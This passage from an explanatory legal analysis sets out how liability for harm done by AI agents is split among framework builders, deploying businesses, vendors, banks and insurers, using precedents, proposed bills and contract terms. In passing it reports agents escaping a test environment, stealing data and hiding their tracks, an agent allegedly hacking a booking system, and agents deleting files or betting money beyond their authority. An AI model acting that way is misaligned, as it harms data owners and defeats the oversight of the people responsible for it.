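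Supporters also argue that if free release brought liability, a company might close its source code or withdraw the framework, and businesses could no longer inspect the software they depend on. That would be a real loss, because researchers found the unbounded loops in 47 agent projects and the gaps in OpenClaw's approval setting by reading source code. Lawmakers could limit the risk by keeping the exceptions for individuals, non-profits and small firms and removing them for large companies. The directive already uses company size to decide which software makers can be shielded from contribution claims.

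## How does American law divide the loss?

The United States has no national counterpart to the EU's product liability directive. If the photo company and its customers were American, state law would govern most of their claims, and much of that law comes from court decisions about physical machines. Many judges also rely on the Restatements, summaries of the law drafted by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents exist on who pays for the damage a rogue agent does, or on how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools. But courts have been deciding for more than fifty years who is liable when a manufacturer leaves off a safety device and the buyer never adds it.

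### Is software a product?

An injured person can usually sue for negligence, which is the default claim, or for product liability if the defendant sells or distributes products commercially. Product liability is strict for manufacturing defects, where one item departs from its intended design, as when a bottle has a cracked neck.

Herbosch (2025) points out in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms* that most harmful AI outputs stem from training, so courts would usually treat them as design defects and weigh the design's risks against its usefulness. Under the Restatement, the claimant must also show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk. A product claim over a missing approval step would therefore resemble a negligence claim, although the court would judge the software rather than the builder's conduct. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the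 University of Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to go further under current law and hold AI makers strictly liable, at least if judges regard AI as socially useful.

Courts have not settled whether software counts as a product. The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property or anything else distributed and used in a similar enough way. In *Rodgers v. Christie* (2020), a federal appeals court held that an algorithm for assessing whether to release defendants before trial was not a product under New Jersey law.

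Megan Garcia sued Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case against either company, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas expressed in the conversations. A federal judge in California had drawn a similar distinction in social media litigation in 2023, examining features such as parental controls one at a time.

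A framework's default settings fall on the design side of that line, because a missing approval step is not an idea or an expression. But *Garcia* decided only whether a lawsuit could proceed, and the companies agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial. As of December 2025, no court had ruled on liability in the chatbot cases (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2025). OpenAI faces about a dozen lawsuits over ChatGPT, according to Axios, and one of those may produce a firmer answer.

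Even where software is a product, two limits matter for the deleted photographs. The first is that product liability covers only commercial distribution. This can include free samples, so a company that gives away a framework to attract customers for its hosted service is a plausible defendant, but three volunteers are not. If the photo company runs the agent only in-house, it distributes nothing, and its customers would have to sue it for negligence or breach of contract. Under the EU directive, by contrast, a business can count as the manufacturer of an agent it built for its own use.

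The other limit is the economic loss rule. A product liability claimant generally has to show injury to a person or damage to property other than the product itself, and cannot recover lost profits alone. American courts have not settled whether digital files are property for this purpose. EU lawmakers answered that question by listing the destruction of private data as a form of damage.

### What the maker of a component answers for

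A framework is normally one component of an agent. Section 5 of the *Restatement Third of Torts: Products Liability* (1998) makes a component maker liable for harm from the finished product in two situations. In the first, a defect in the component causes the harm. In the second, the maker substantially participates in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration makes the product defective, and that defect causes the harm. A firm that supplies a sound component and takes no role in the design is not liable if its customer builds something dangerous with it. According to the official commentary, every supplier would otherwise need enough expertise to review its customers' decisions.

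Under the commentary, a component's maker does not substantially participate in integrating it merely by giving technical advice about it or building a sound part to the buyer's specifications. The photo framework's builder published a manual and perhaps answered questions on a forum, which falls well short of substantial participation. A vendor whose engineers spent a month at the photo company choosing the storage agent's tools and permissions would face a much greater risk of liability. In *Garcia*, the judge let such a claim proceed against Google because the plaintiff had plausibly alleged that Google substantially participated in integrating its models into the app.

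The American rule resembles the EU's defence for component makers but reverses the burden of proof. The customers would have to prove that the framework itself was defective or that its builder helped to design the agent. With an open-source framework, they usually have no chance of proving that the builder helped, so their claim depends on whether software that can delete an archive without requiring confirmation is defective.

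The closest precedent for the builder is probably *Zaza v. Marquess & Nell*, which New Jersey's highest court decided in 1996. A worker suffered burns when a tank in a coffee-processing plant overflowed. The firm that fabricated the tank had followed the plant designer's specifications, which left safety devices to others. The court held that the fabricator was not liable, because a tank without alarms is not dangerous until someone connects it to a dangerous system.

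### The punch press and the school bus

The same court had reached a different result for a complete machine in *Bexiga v. Havir Manufacturing* (1972). A young man was placing pieces of metal under the ram of a punch press and pressing a foot pedal to operate it when the ram crushed his hand. Havir had sold the press with no safety device. An engineer testified that Havir could have fitted a guard, or a pair of buttons that required both hands to press, keeping them clear of the ram. Buyers customarily added such devices themselves, because the right one depended on the job.

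Framework builders argue much the same thing when they say that only the business knows what its agent will do. The court rejected Havir's argument. If a finished product needs a safety device and the maker can feasibly install one, expecting someone else to do so does not excuse the maker. The court would not leave the matter to "the haphazard conduct of the ultimate purchaser". It also refused to let Havir blame the worker for carelessness, because the device would have guarded against a momentary lapse. An employee who clicks "approve" at the end of a long series of prompts is in a similar position to that worker.

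New York gives more weight to the buyer's choice. In *Scarangella v. Thomas Built Buses* (1999), a school bus reversing in a bus company's yard hit Concetta Scarangella, who worked there as a driver. Thomas, the manufacturer, offered an optional alarm that sounded automatically when a bus reversed. The bus company knew about the alarm but chose not to buy it. Its yard was in a residential area, where dozens of alarms every morning would have disturbed the neighbours, and it told its drivers to use the horn instead.

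The state's highest court ruled for Thomas. It held that a product is not defective for lacking an optional safety device if three conditions are met: the buyer thoroughly knows the product and its use and actually knows the device is available; the product has normal uses in which it is not unreasonably dangerous without the device; and the buyer can weigh the benefits and risks of going without the device for the buyer's own intended use. The buyer is then better placed than the maker to decide whether to go without it. If any condition is not met, the ordinary rules on defective design apply.

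The person who gets hurt may have had no part in the decision. Because workers' compensation usually prevents an employee from suing her employer, the ruling left Scarangella with little prospect of full damages from anyone. In *Fasolas v. Bobcat of New York* (2019), a rental business had bought a loader without an optional protective door, and a customer died when a tree came into the open cab. The court held that *Scarangella* applies to rental businesses too, and ordered a new trial because the jury had not received the proper test. The photo company's 4,000 customers could at least sue the company, since none of them works for it.

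### An approval step that comes switched off

The approval step in the photo company's framework resembles the bus alarm. The builder offers it, the business decides whether to use it, and some businesses have good reasons to do without it. The table applies the New York conditions to both.

| Condition | The bus company | The photo company |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer thoroughly knows the product and is actually aware of the device | Met: it ran a fleet and had turned the alarm down | Not met: it never opened the approval setting |
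| The product is reasonably safe without the device in some normal uses | Met: drivers could sound the horn in the yard | Probably met: many agents only read files or work on disposable copies |
| The buyer can weigh the risks for its own use | Met: it knew its yard, its drivers and its neighbours | Partly met: it knew the archive was irreplaceable, but not that the agent could delete without asking |

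The builder would lose this defence on the first condition, because "actually aware" is a demanding standard and a line deep in a manual proves only that the business could have known. A notice that appears when a business grants deletion rights would be stronger evidence. A setup screen that made the business choose would be stronger still, although a court might doubt that a hurried click was the "well-considered decision" the judges had in mind.

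On these conditions, a builder is much safer if it ships the approval step switched on. A business that then turns it off can hardly claim that it didn't know the step existed. The many Claude Code users who bypassed its permission checks had at least seen them. If the step ships switched off, the builder has to prove what the business knew, and it has often never heard of that business. The condition also fails where a setting does less than it appears to. A business that required approval in OpenClaw, without knowing that the setting had no effect on the file tools, did not choose to give up that protection.

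Changing a software default costs the builder almost nothing, whereas a bus alarm costs money to make and fit, so the argument that the safer design was reasonable is stronger for software. But a business can also switch on an approval step at any time, without the workshop visit each bus needed to have an alarm fitted later. The longer the business leaves the step off, the more the decision looks like its own.

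Even if the builder lost the *Scarangella* defence, the customers would still have to prove several things to hold the builder liable. They would have to show that requiring approval before deletion was a reasonable alternative design, that the framework was unreasonably dangerous without it, and that it would have saved the pictures. The tighter defaults in several coding agents would help them prove the first point. The builder would answer that some businesses need agents that delete without asking, and that its framework is a component like the tank in *Zaza*.

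How complete the framework was when the company downloaded it should matter a great deal. A library that contains only a loop and some interfaces cannot delete anything until the business writes a tool and connects a model, so it looks like the tank. A package that includes working deletion tools and needs only an account with a model developer to run is closer to the punch press. The photo framework came with deletion tools that ran without approval by default, so *Bexiga* is the better comparison, though an imperfect one, because the framework couldn't select a file to delete until someone supplied a model and a mission.

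A contract term does not easily reverse this. In *Rosado v. Proctor & Schwartz* (1985), a manufacturer sold a textile machine under a contract that left safety devices to the buyer. When an injured worker sued, the manufacturer tried to pass the loss to the buyer, but New York's highest court refused to allow it. The court saw no reason to let the manufacturer, which knew the dangers best, transfer its duty through standard wording.

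### The business that set the mission

The photo company almost certainly owed its customers reasonable care, because it stored the pictures, granted the deletion rights and wrote the mission. Courts often judge carelessness by Judge Learned Hand's formula, which requires a precaution if it would have cost less than the harm it would be expected to prevent. If there was a one in 500 chance of losing $600,000, the company should have been willing to spend up to $1,200 to remove the risk. Keeping a copy of the archive out of the agent's reach might have cost more than that, but withholding the deletion rights until someone had read the mission properly would have cost almost nothing.

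Herbosch argues that users should bear more responsibility the better able they are to make an informed decision. A doctor who knows a tool's error rate and relies on it blindly should not be able to pass the loss to its developer. Someone who cannot realistically understand a complex system is less able to prevent harm, so the developer should bear more of the loss. Herbosch writes about developers and users in general, but the distinction fits this case well. The company understood its own archive and could see that the mission did not mention it, but it did not understand the framework's approval setting, which the builder could have explained in a sentence.

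Causation is harder to prove, because a claimant normally has to show that care would more likely than not have prevented the harm. If the company's employee would have done no better than Anthropic's paid testers, who refused 13.6% of dangerous commands, the customers can't show this for a missing approval step and recover nothing for it. Herbosch suggests borrowing the doctrine of loss of chance from medical malpractice. Where a doctor's mistake deprived a patient of a chance of recovery, some courts award the full loss multiplied by the probability that proper treatment would have avoided it. On a total loss of $600,000, a 13.6% chance would entitle the customers to $81,600.

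That would be fairer to the customers than all-or-nothing recovery, but it would reward whichever side found the better expert. A builder would cite the 13.6%. The customers would reply that a single prompt naming 4,000 people's files would have stood out, and might put the chance at 80%, or $480,000. Many states confine the doctrine to medicine and some reject it altogether, so neither side can count on it.

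### What an agent tells customers

A business is also responsible for what its agent says. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a Canadian decision, but lawyers elsewhere cite it because the airline's argument was bold. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's website chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. The chatbot linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel.

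Air Canada refused the refund. It in effect suggested to a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal found this remarkable and held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. It also held that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He received C$812.02, including interest and fees.

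The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the case concerned a statement rather than an action. Whoever supplied Air Canada's chatbot was not a party to the case, and any claim the airline had against that supplier would have depended largely on their contract. In American law, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, similarly allows a business to be bound by a contract its software makes even if no employee reviewed it. If the photo company's support agent promised a customer lifetime storage for $10, the company could not escape the contract just because no person wrote the offer, though it might still argue that the offer was an obvious mistake.

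### When the vendor acts for the employer

*Mobley v. Workday* moves responsibility from the configuring business towards the vendor. Workday sells software that employers use to screen job applicants. Derek Mobley, who is Black, over forty and has a disability, applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used it, and every employer rejected him. One rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he had applied. He sued Workday rather than the employers.

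Workday argued that it was not Mobley's employer and only supplied a tool. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let his discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday was the employers' agent. She used "agent" in its older legal sense of someone to whom another person delegates a task. Federal employment discrimination law could apply to Workday if employers had delegated to it their traditional job of rejecting some candidates and advancing others. She thought it made no difference that software did the work. In May 2025 she let Mobley notify other applicants aged forty and over so that they could join the age discrimination claim. Neither ruling decided whether Workday discriminated against anyone.

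The judge distinguished software that takes part in the decision from software that merely applies the employer's own criteria. The retailer's hiring system described earlier can do both. If the employer sets it to exclude anyone without a driving licence, the vendor is only supplying a filter. But if the vendor's model scores applicants for "fit" and screens out the bottom half, the vendor has taken over part of the selection. The argument that the vendor is the employer's agent is therefore stronger when the employer leaves the vendor's scoring untouched than when it writes every rule itself.

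This reasoning could apply to a hosted platform that ranks applicants on its own servers. It is much less likely to apply to a framework builder whose code runs on the employer's machines, because no employer has delegated hiring to a builder that doesn't know the employer exists. The photo company would be the employer either way, and adding the vendor as a defendant would not release the company from liability.

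### Splitting the bill

When more than one party is at fault, a jury usually assigns each a percentage. Suppose the freelance photographer whose client files were in the deleted archive can sue both firms in negligence for her $50,000 loss. The jury puts 20% of the fault on her for keeping no other copy, 56% on the photo company and 24% on the framework builder. She recovers $40,000, of which the company should ultimately pay $28,000 and the builder $12,000.

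How much the photographer collects depends on the state. In California she can claim the whole $40,000 of financial loss from the company, which may then seek $12,000 from the builder. In Florida each defendant generally pays only its own share, so if the builder is a bankrupt start-up, she gets $28,000. A Florida jury can also assign fault to someone who is not in the lawsuit. This would give the photo company an incentive to blame an absent volunteer, since each percentage point of fault moved to the volunteer saves the company $500, which the photographer is unlikely to recover.

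Her own share of the fault can matter even more. If the jury found her 60% at fault for having no backup, she would still recover $20,000 in California or New York. In Texas she would get nothing, because the state bars claimants who are more than half to blame. A few states, including Virginia and Maryland, still bar most claimants who were negligent at all.

The jury sets the percentages without a formula. Even if each firm shows by replay that the other could have prevented most of the harm, the jury must still choose numbers that add up to 100.

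### Laws written with AI in mind

American lawmakers have begun to name the parties, but they disagree about which one to pursue. A recent series of break-ins by agents made the question urgent. According to the Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment, tried to steal data and covered their tracks in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

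The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits such cases poorly. Johnson (2026), in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, explains that prosecutors must prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised. No one at the AI companies told an agent to break in. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, said he would not look to that law as it now stands. Elimu Kajunju, a technology lawyer, thinks the companies' position weakens with each incident, because only the first company could say it did not know that agents might do this. The same reasoning could apply to a business that keeps running an agent after it has broken into someone's system. Others told Johnson that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator, could treat such hacks as an unfair or deceptive practice.

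The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent telling Congress that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, warned that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". It is also unclear whom Bessent's formula would count as the creator when three firms separately supplied an agent's model, framework and permissions.

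| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it covers | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 316 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Anyone who developed, modified or used the AI | Removes the defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously |
| Colorado, SB 26-189 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Developers and deployers of tools for important decisions, such as hiring | Duties to document and disclose, enforced by the state attorney general |
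| Hawley-Murphy AI Agent Accountability Act | Announced on 1 October 2026 | Operators and developers of agents | Criminal and civil liability for hacking |
| CLAIM Act | Discussion draft of 7 October 2026 | Developers | Liability for harm even where the developer took reasonable care |
| AI LEAD Act | Senate bill from 2025 | Developers first, deployers in some cases | A federal right to sue over defective AI systems |

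AB 316 is the only one of the five already in force, and it changes less than its wording may suggest. It adds a section to California's Civil Code that bars defendants from arguing that the AI acted on its own. Neither the photo company nor the framework builder could argue that the agent itself chose to delete the pictures. Each could still dispute causation and foreseeability, and present evidence of the other's fault.

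In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law that would have required both developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The legislature postponed it, then replaced it in 2026 with a narrower one. Under the new law, a developer must give its customers documentation, and the business using the tool must tell people about the tool and explain decisions that go against them. The new law could cover the photo company's hiring agent but not its storage agent. Private individuals cannot sue under it, but they can still sue under ordinary discrimination law.

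The bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, sets different standards for developers and operators. In 葉's account, an operator would be liable if it knows that its agent will recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of it. "Should have known" is much easier to prove than actual knowledge, so the developer would bear the heavier burden. A configuring business that never asked what its agent could do might escape liability, so the bill could encourage businesses not to ask.

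The bill would not help with the lost photographs, because the company owned the storage and had given the agent permission to delete from it. It might apply to the man in Australia whose agent allegedly hacked a fitness class's booking system, if he lived in America and knew what his agent was likely to do. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, describes the bill as introduced, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that the senators announced it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that Hawley disagrees with the White House and much of his party in calling for regulation.

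A draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, goes further against developers. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue them, and Stanciuc reports that reasonable care would be no defence. The press release in Targeted News Service presents the draft as a way to hold AI developers accountable for harm "caused by their agents". That phrase fits a company that sells a finished agent better than it fits a framework builder, since the photo company's agent was not the builder's in any ordinary sense. If the final text counted whoever assembles an agent as its developer, the photo company would be strictly liable, although it is probably the firm the bill's supporters had least in mind.

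The AI LEAD Act comes closest to fully dividing responsibility between builder and business. Drug and Device Law Blog lists four grounds for suing a developer under the Act: negligent design, negligent failure to warn, breach of an express warranty, and strict liability for an unreasonably dangerous defect. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that a deployer may be liable for modifying the system without authorisation or misusing it, but can ask the court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent. A draft from Senator Blackburn's office includes similar grounds for suing developers, and would also apply to deployers that substantially modify a system or intentionally misuse it.

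A business that configures its agent in ordinary ways might fall outside both proposals. Raising a step cap through a setting the vendor provides is hardly an unauthorised modification, and "cut storage costs by 20%" is a careless instruction but probably not an intentional misuse. A business that rented its agent from a large vendor could then leave the vendor to defend the case. The photo company would be in a weaker position. The framework it used might qualify as an AI system under the AI LEAD Act, since Barnes & Thornburg describe the Act's definition as covering software that uses algorithms to make or assist in decisions, even as part of a larger system. But the three volunteers behind the framework could not pay damages, and the company may itself count as a developer of the agent it put together. Its suppliers' terms might also leave it to bear the loss. The Act's drafters seem to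 have anticipated this problem, since the text published by the U.S. Congress has a separate title on unconscionable limits on liability.

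## How far can contracts and insurance move the loss?

An arbitrator can find a vendor wholly at fault and still leave most of the loss with the business, because the two firms agreed beforehand how much the vendor would pay. Builders of free frameworks disclaim liability in the licence, while vendors that charge for their products use more kinds of clause. A cap limits how much one party can recover from the other, and an indemnity obliges one party to cover claims that outsiders bring against the other. Vendors may also give a warranty, but typically they promise only that the software will work as its documentation describes. That would not help a business whose agent deletes files in a way the documentation describes.

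### What a cap does to a large loss

TermScout, a firm that rates contracts, reported in 2025 that 88% of AI vendors capped their own liability. OpenAI's terms for businesses limit a customer's recovery to what it paid in the previous twelve months and require binding arbitration of disputes, according to *OpenAI Business Terms*, a machine-written summary from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms.

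Suppose a business pays a vendor €60,000 a year under a cap of this kind, and its agent causes a €900,000 loss. Even if the vendor was wholly at fault, it pays only €60,000, and the business bears the other €840,000. If the business pays monthly and the accident happens three months into the contract, the business has paid only €15,000 in fees, so the vendor pays €15,000 and the business bears €885,000.

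Vendors have a fair argument for caps on their liability. The size of the loss depends heavily on the permissions the customer grants, and without a cap the vendor would have to charge cautious customers for the risks that others take. But the cap also applies when a flaw in the vendor's own approval setting caused the loss, even though the customer could not have found the flaw.

Courts don't enforce every cap on liability. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a fire-alarm company had failed to pass on signals from a burning Manhattan skyscraper and relied on a clause limiting its liability. New York's highest court held that such a clause does not protect a grossly negligent firm, and left a jury to decide whether the company had been grossly negligent. German courts also refuse to enforce standard terms that limit liability for gross negligence, even between businesses. But gross negligence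 is hard to prove.

### When the customer's settings decide who pays

Some vendors' terms now refer explicitly to the customer's configuration. PromptArmor's *Vendors are Deflecting Liability for Anything 'AI'* quotes or summarises recent clauses from several companies. PromptArmor sells alerts about such changes, so it has a reason to make them look alarming, but the quoted wording is fairly alarming in itself. The table compares two of its examples, Splunk (which sells software for monitoring computer systems) and Docker (which sells tools for packaging and running programs), with OpenAI's terms as ConductAtlas summarises them.

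| Vendor | Who answers for the agent's actions | What the vendor still accepts | Choices that cost the customer protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (agent terms changed 30 September 2026) | The user, who must give clear instructions, set limits and monitor the agent, and is liable for its transactions | Up to twelve months' fees, plus an indemnity for intellectual property claims | Disabling safety features or modifying outputs can end the indemnity |
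| Splunk (2026 or earlier) | Primarily the customer, who must review and approve the agent's actions | Defects in its AI features, gross negligence, misconduct and breach of its explicit obligations | Misuse, misconfiguration or missing human approval can make the customer indemnify Splunk |
| Docker (2026 or earlier) | The customer | No liability for an agent's actions, output or omissions | None is needed, since the customer indemnifies Docker for claims arising from an agent's actions |

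Under a clause like Splunk's, the photo company would have a weak case because it left approval off. Such a clause can count against a customer that never knew the setting existed, unlike New York's rule on optional safety devices. The company could still argue that hiding the approval step deep in the configuration was itself a defect, and Splunk appears to accept responsibility for defects.

Docker's disclaimer applies "regardless of whether such actions were authorized, anticipated, or foreseeable". A customer suing for negligence would normally try to show that the vendor should have foreseen the danger. Here, proving that would not help the customer unless a court refused to enforce the disclaimer.

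The intellectual property indemnity gives a business limited protection against losses caused by agents. It would help if, for example, a publisher sued over text that an agent had copied, but not if the agent had deleted a customer's files. ConductAtlas counts six conditions under which OpenAI's customers may bear infringement claims themselves, including where they supplied inputs without the necessary rights or where third-party content is involved. In 2023, Microsoft promised to defend commercial Copilot customers against copyright claims if they had used the product's built-in guardrails and content filters. A business that loosens a safety setting to stop interruptions may therefore lose legal as well as technical protection.

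Contracts can also leave no supplier responsible for a loss. ElevenLabs, which sells generated speech and video, disclaims all liability relating to outside providers and their output. According to PromptArmor, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make up a major part of the service. A customer that deals only with ElevenLabs has no contract with those developers, so it may have no contractual claim against anyone if the fault was in the model.

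Vendors can also change the product during the contract. In a 2025 version of its services agreement, OpenAI promises notice when an update materially reduces functionality. An update that makes an agent more capable and more likely to act on its own might not reduce functionality, but it could make the permissions a business has already granted dangerous. A business with enough bargaining power should ask for notice of any change of model and a higher cap on the vendor's liability for damage to data.

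### The bank's terms

When an agent moves money, the business's contract with its bank also applies. As of September 2026, JPMorgan Chase's *Terms of use* for chase.com make anyone who deploys an AI agent responsible for its errors, even if it "exceeds the authority you gave it". Under these terms, if a bookkeeping agent told to pay one invoice pays forty, the business cannot avoid responsibility by telling the bank that it authorized only one payment.

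The terms also require agents to identify themselves, label all their traffic "clearly and deterministically", and answer truthfully when asked whether they are human. PromptArmor objects that no language model can guarantee a truthful answer every time. PromptArmor is right about the answers, but ordinary code in the framework or tool integration can attach the label without involving the model. The business has to meet both the labelling and truthfulness requirements, even though someone else may have written the code that determines whether it can.

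Under these terms, anyone who uses the bank's systems to access data about accounts that they neither own nor have authority to use must indemnify the bank for resulting losses, including those from a data breach. This applies even if a platform vendor's contract with the account holder provides otherwise. A vendor that hosts a client's bookkeeping agent may therefore owe the bank for losses that its own customer terms exclude.

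On 27 October, JPMorgan changed the terms for its digital services to forbid third parties from logging in with a customer's credentials (Colliander 2026, *Bankerna*). Under the new terms, a customer who lets an outside AI in anyway takes on all the risks and losses, even when the agent does something unintended. Chief executive Jamie Dimon said the bank was blocking outside agents from logging in to or acting on customer accounts, citing security risks (Hong 2026, *'You don't want rogue agents'*).

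JPMorgan Chase's *Digital Services Agreement* (2026) also covers its online platforms for businesses. In the 18 March version, customers accept the bank's records of their instructions as conclusive unless there is an obvious error. A business that wants to dispute what its agent ordered would need very good logs of its own, which still might not be enough.

Other American banks have made similar changes. Since 24 November, Wells Fargo has treated an agent's instructions as the customer's own, and it accepts no duty to check the agent's authority. Customers must withdraw that authority in time and keep proof that they did so, and they remain liable until they have told the bank. Elaine Duffus, a consultant at Wolters Kluwer, asked what happens if a customer can prove they ordered the agent to stop but it carries on. Citi's new terms leave customers with the loss even if someone hacks their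 AI tool, but the terms do not apply to Citi's own agents.

The banks' terms apply only as far as the law allows. Regulation E, a federal rule, limits consumers' liability for unauthorised electronic transfers, normally to $50 for a lost or stolen card reported within two business days. If a customer gave someone access, that person's transfers count as unauthorised only after the customer tells the bank that the access has ended. Colliander notes that no regulator or court has decided whether an AI agent is such a person. PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that California is examining whether major banks are shifting these losses unfairly. Regulation E doesn't protect business accounts, so a configuring business stands to gain less than a consumer from a ruling on that question.

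Robinhood, an investment app, combines the same kind of clause with technical limits. Its customers assume "all risk for orders placed by your AI agent", according to American Banker's *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn*. Robinhood also keeps the agent's money in a separate account and lets customers set hard spending limits and shut the agent off with a button. If a customer puts $5,000 in that account and the agent can't borrow or reach anything else, the most it can lose is $5,000. A business can use the same arrangement for its own payment agent, whatever its bank's terms are.

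### People who never signed

None of these clauses binds an injured stranger, and EU law bars firms from excluding product liability to injured people. A contract can still change who finally pays. Suppose the photo company had rented its agent from a hosted platform, and 4,000 customers recovered €600,000 from the platform's vendor for a defect. An indemnity like Docker's might let the vendor reclaim the whole sum from the company, even though the company had not caused the defect.

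Courts may resist using a contract to shift the loss to the business, as New York's highest court did with the standard wording in *Rosado v. Proctor & Schwartz*. The vendor's lawyer would try to distinguish the case by pointing to a clearly written indemnity that the business had negotiated. That argument is weaker against small customers, who rarely negotiate one. An indemnity is also worth only what the other firm can pay, so a vendor that holds indemnities from thousands of small businesses may recover little after a large accident.

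A contract between a vendor and its customer does not bind regulators. A vendor can agree to store the logs for a customer's hiring agent, but if the customer is the provider under the AI Act, it still has to meet the provider's duties. If the vendor loses the logs, the customer may be able to claim damages for breach of contract, up to the contract's liability cap, but it cannot defend itself to the regulator by showing that the vendor had agreed to store them.

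As of early December 2026, the AI Office does not appear to have published the voluntary model terms that the AI Act envisages for supplier agreements. In March 2025, a group of public buyers supported by the European Commission published model clauses for purchasing AI, but those are for public bodies buying from a vendor. The photo company could borrow some of the wording on documentation and logs, but it would still have to persuade a much larger supplier to sign.

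### What insurance covers

A business left with an €840,000 loss can turn to its insurer if it has the right policy. American general liability insurance covers injury and damage to tangible property, but its standard wording does not count electronic data as tangible. It would therefore not normally cover deleted photographs, whether a person or an agent deleted them. Cyber policies vary, but many centre on attacks and other security failures, so they may not cover the photo company's agent, which used permissions the company had granted. Professional liability insurance is probably the best fit, because it covers mistakes a firm makes in serving its customers.

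Insurers have started to exclude AI from these policies. Verisk, which writes standard forms for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, covering any actual or alleged use of AI. Under that wording, the photo company would probably get nothing, even if a court blamed the manager who wrote the mission. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG and Great American had also sought American regulators' permission to offer AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

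Some insurers sell separate cover for AI that pays when a system performs worse than an agreed standard. Examples are Munich Re's aiSure and a policy that the Canadian start-up Armilla introduced in 2025 with insurers at Lloyd's of London. This cover suits a chatbot whose accuracy falls, but it is a poor match for the storage agent, which cut costs as instructed and may never have missed a performance target.

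The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, ties insurance to an audit against its own standard, AIUC-1, which includes safeguards against unsafe tool calls. At least one specialist therefore considers what an agent can do. A general insurer that asks only whether a business uses AI cannot distinguish a firm whose agent reads invoices from one whose agent can delete an archive.

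When an insurer asks about permissions and approval steps, the business needs to know what its settings cover. A firm using OpenClaw might truthfully report that it had switched approval on, without realising that the setting doesn't apply to the file tools. If it also stated that no file could change without approval, the insurer might refuse to pay because that answer was wrong.

A business that signs an indemnity clause like Docker's may be promising to pay claims that its own insurer will not cover, because liability policies often exclude liability that a business has only because of a contract. The business should show the clause to its insurer before signing.

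Researchers from Microsoft Research, Columbia University, Google DeepMind and two smaller firms have proposed another arrangement, the Agentic Risk Standard. Fortune (2026) illustrates the need for it with an agent that is told to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars and loses the money on an unauthorised bet. The standard borrows from insurance, clearing houses and escrow, in which a third party holds money until the work is done. This could work well for payments, where someone can hold or replace the money at risk. It would help less with lost family photographs, since a payout cannot restore them.

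Even a policy that covers the accident may leave a large gap. Suppose the business with the €840,000 shortfall has insurance that pays up to €500,000 after the business bears the first €25,000. The insurer pays €500,000, and the business bears the remaining €340,000. An insurer that pays a claim can normally pursue whoever caused the loss, but here the vendor has already paid up to its cap, so the insurer can recover nothing more from it.

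## Which division of responsibility would prevent most harm?

Insurance and contracts determine who bears a loss after an accident. Economists who study accident law look at what firms do beforehand, because a firm that expects to pay for an accident has a reason to prevent it. By their standard, a liability rule can compensate every victim and still work badly if the firm that pays could have done little to prevent the loss.

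### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that accident law should minimize the total of the harm from accidents and the expense of preventing them. He proposed placing a loss on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can reduce that total most cheaply. That party then decides which precautions are worthwhile, so a court doesn't have to.

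Suppose a business runs an agent for a year, and the agent has a 2% chance of causing the business's customers a €100,000 loss. The expected loss is €2,000. The framework builder could halve the chance by shipping a safer default, which would cost €50,000 a year, or €25 for each of the framework's 2,000 deployments. The business could cut the chance by 80% by narrowing the agent's permissions, which would cost €300 in staff time. These figures are invented, and each precaution is assumed to work equally well with or without the other.

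| Precautions | Chance of the loss | Expected loss | Cost of precautions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | €2,000 | €0 | €2,000 |
| Safer default only | 1% | €1,000 | €25 | €1,025 |
| Narrower permissions only | 0.4% | €400 | €300 | €700 |
| Both | 0.2% | €200 | €325 | €525 |

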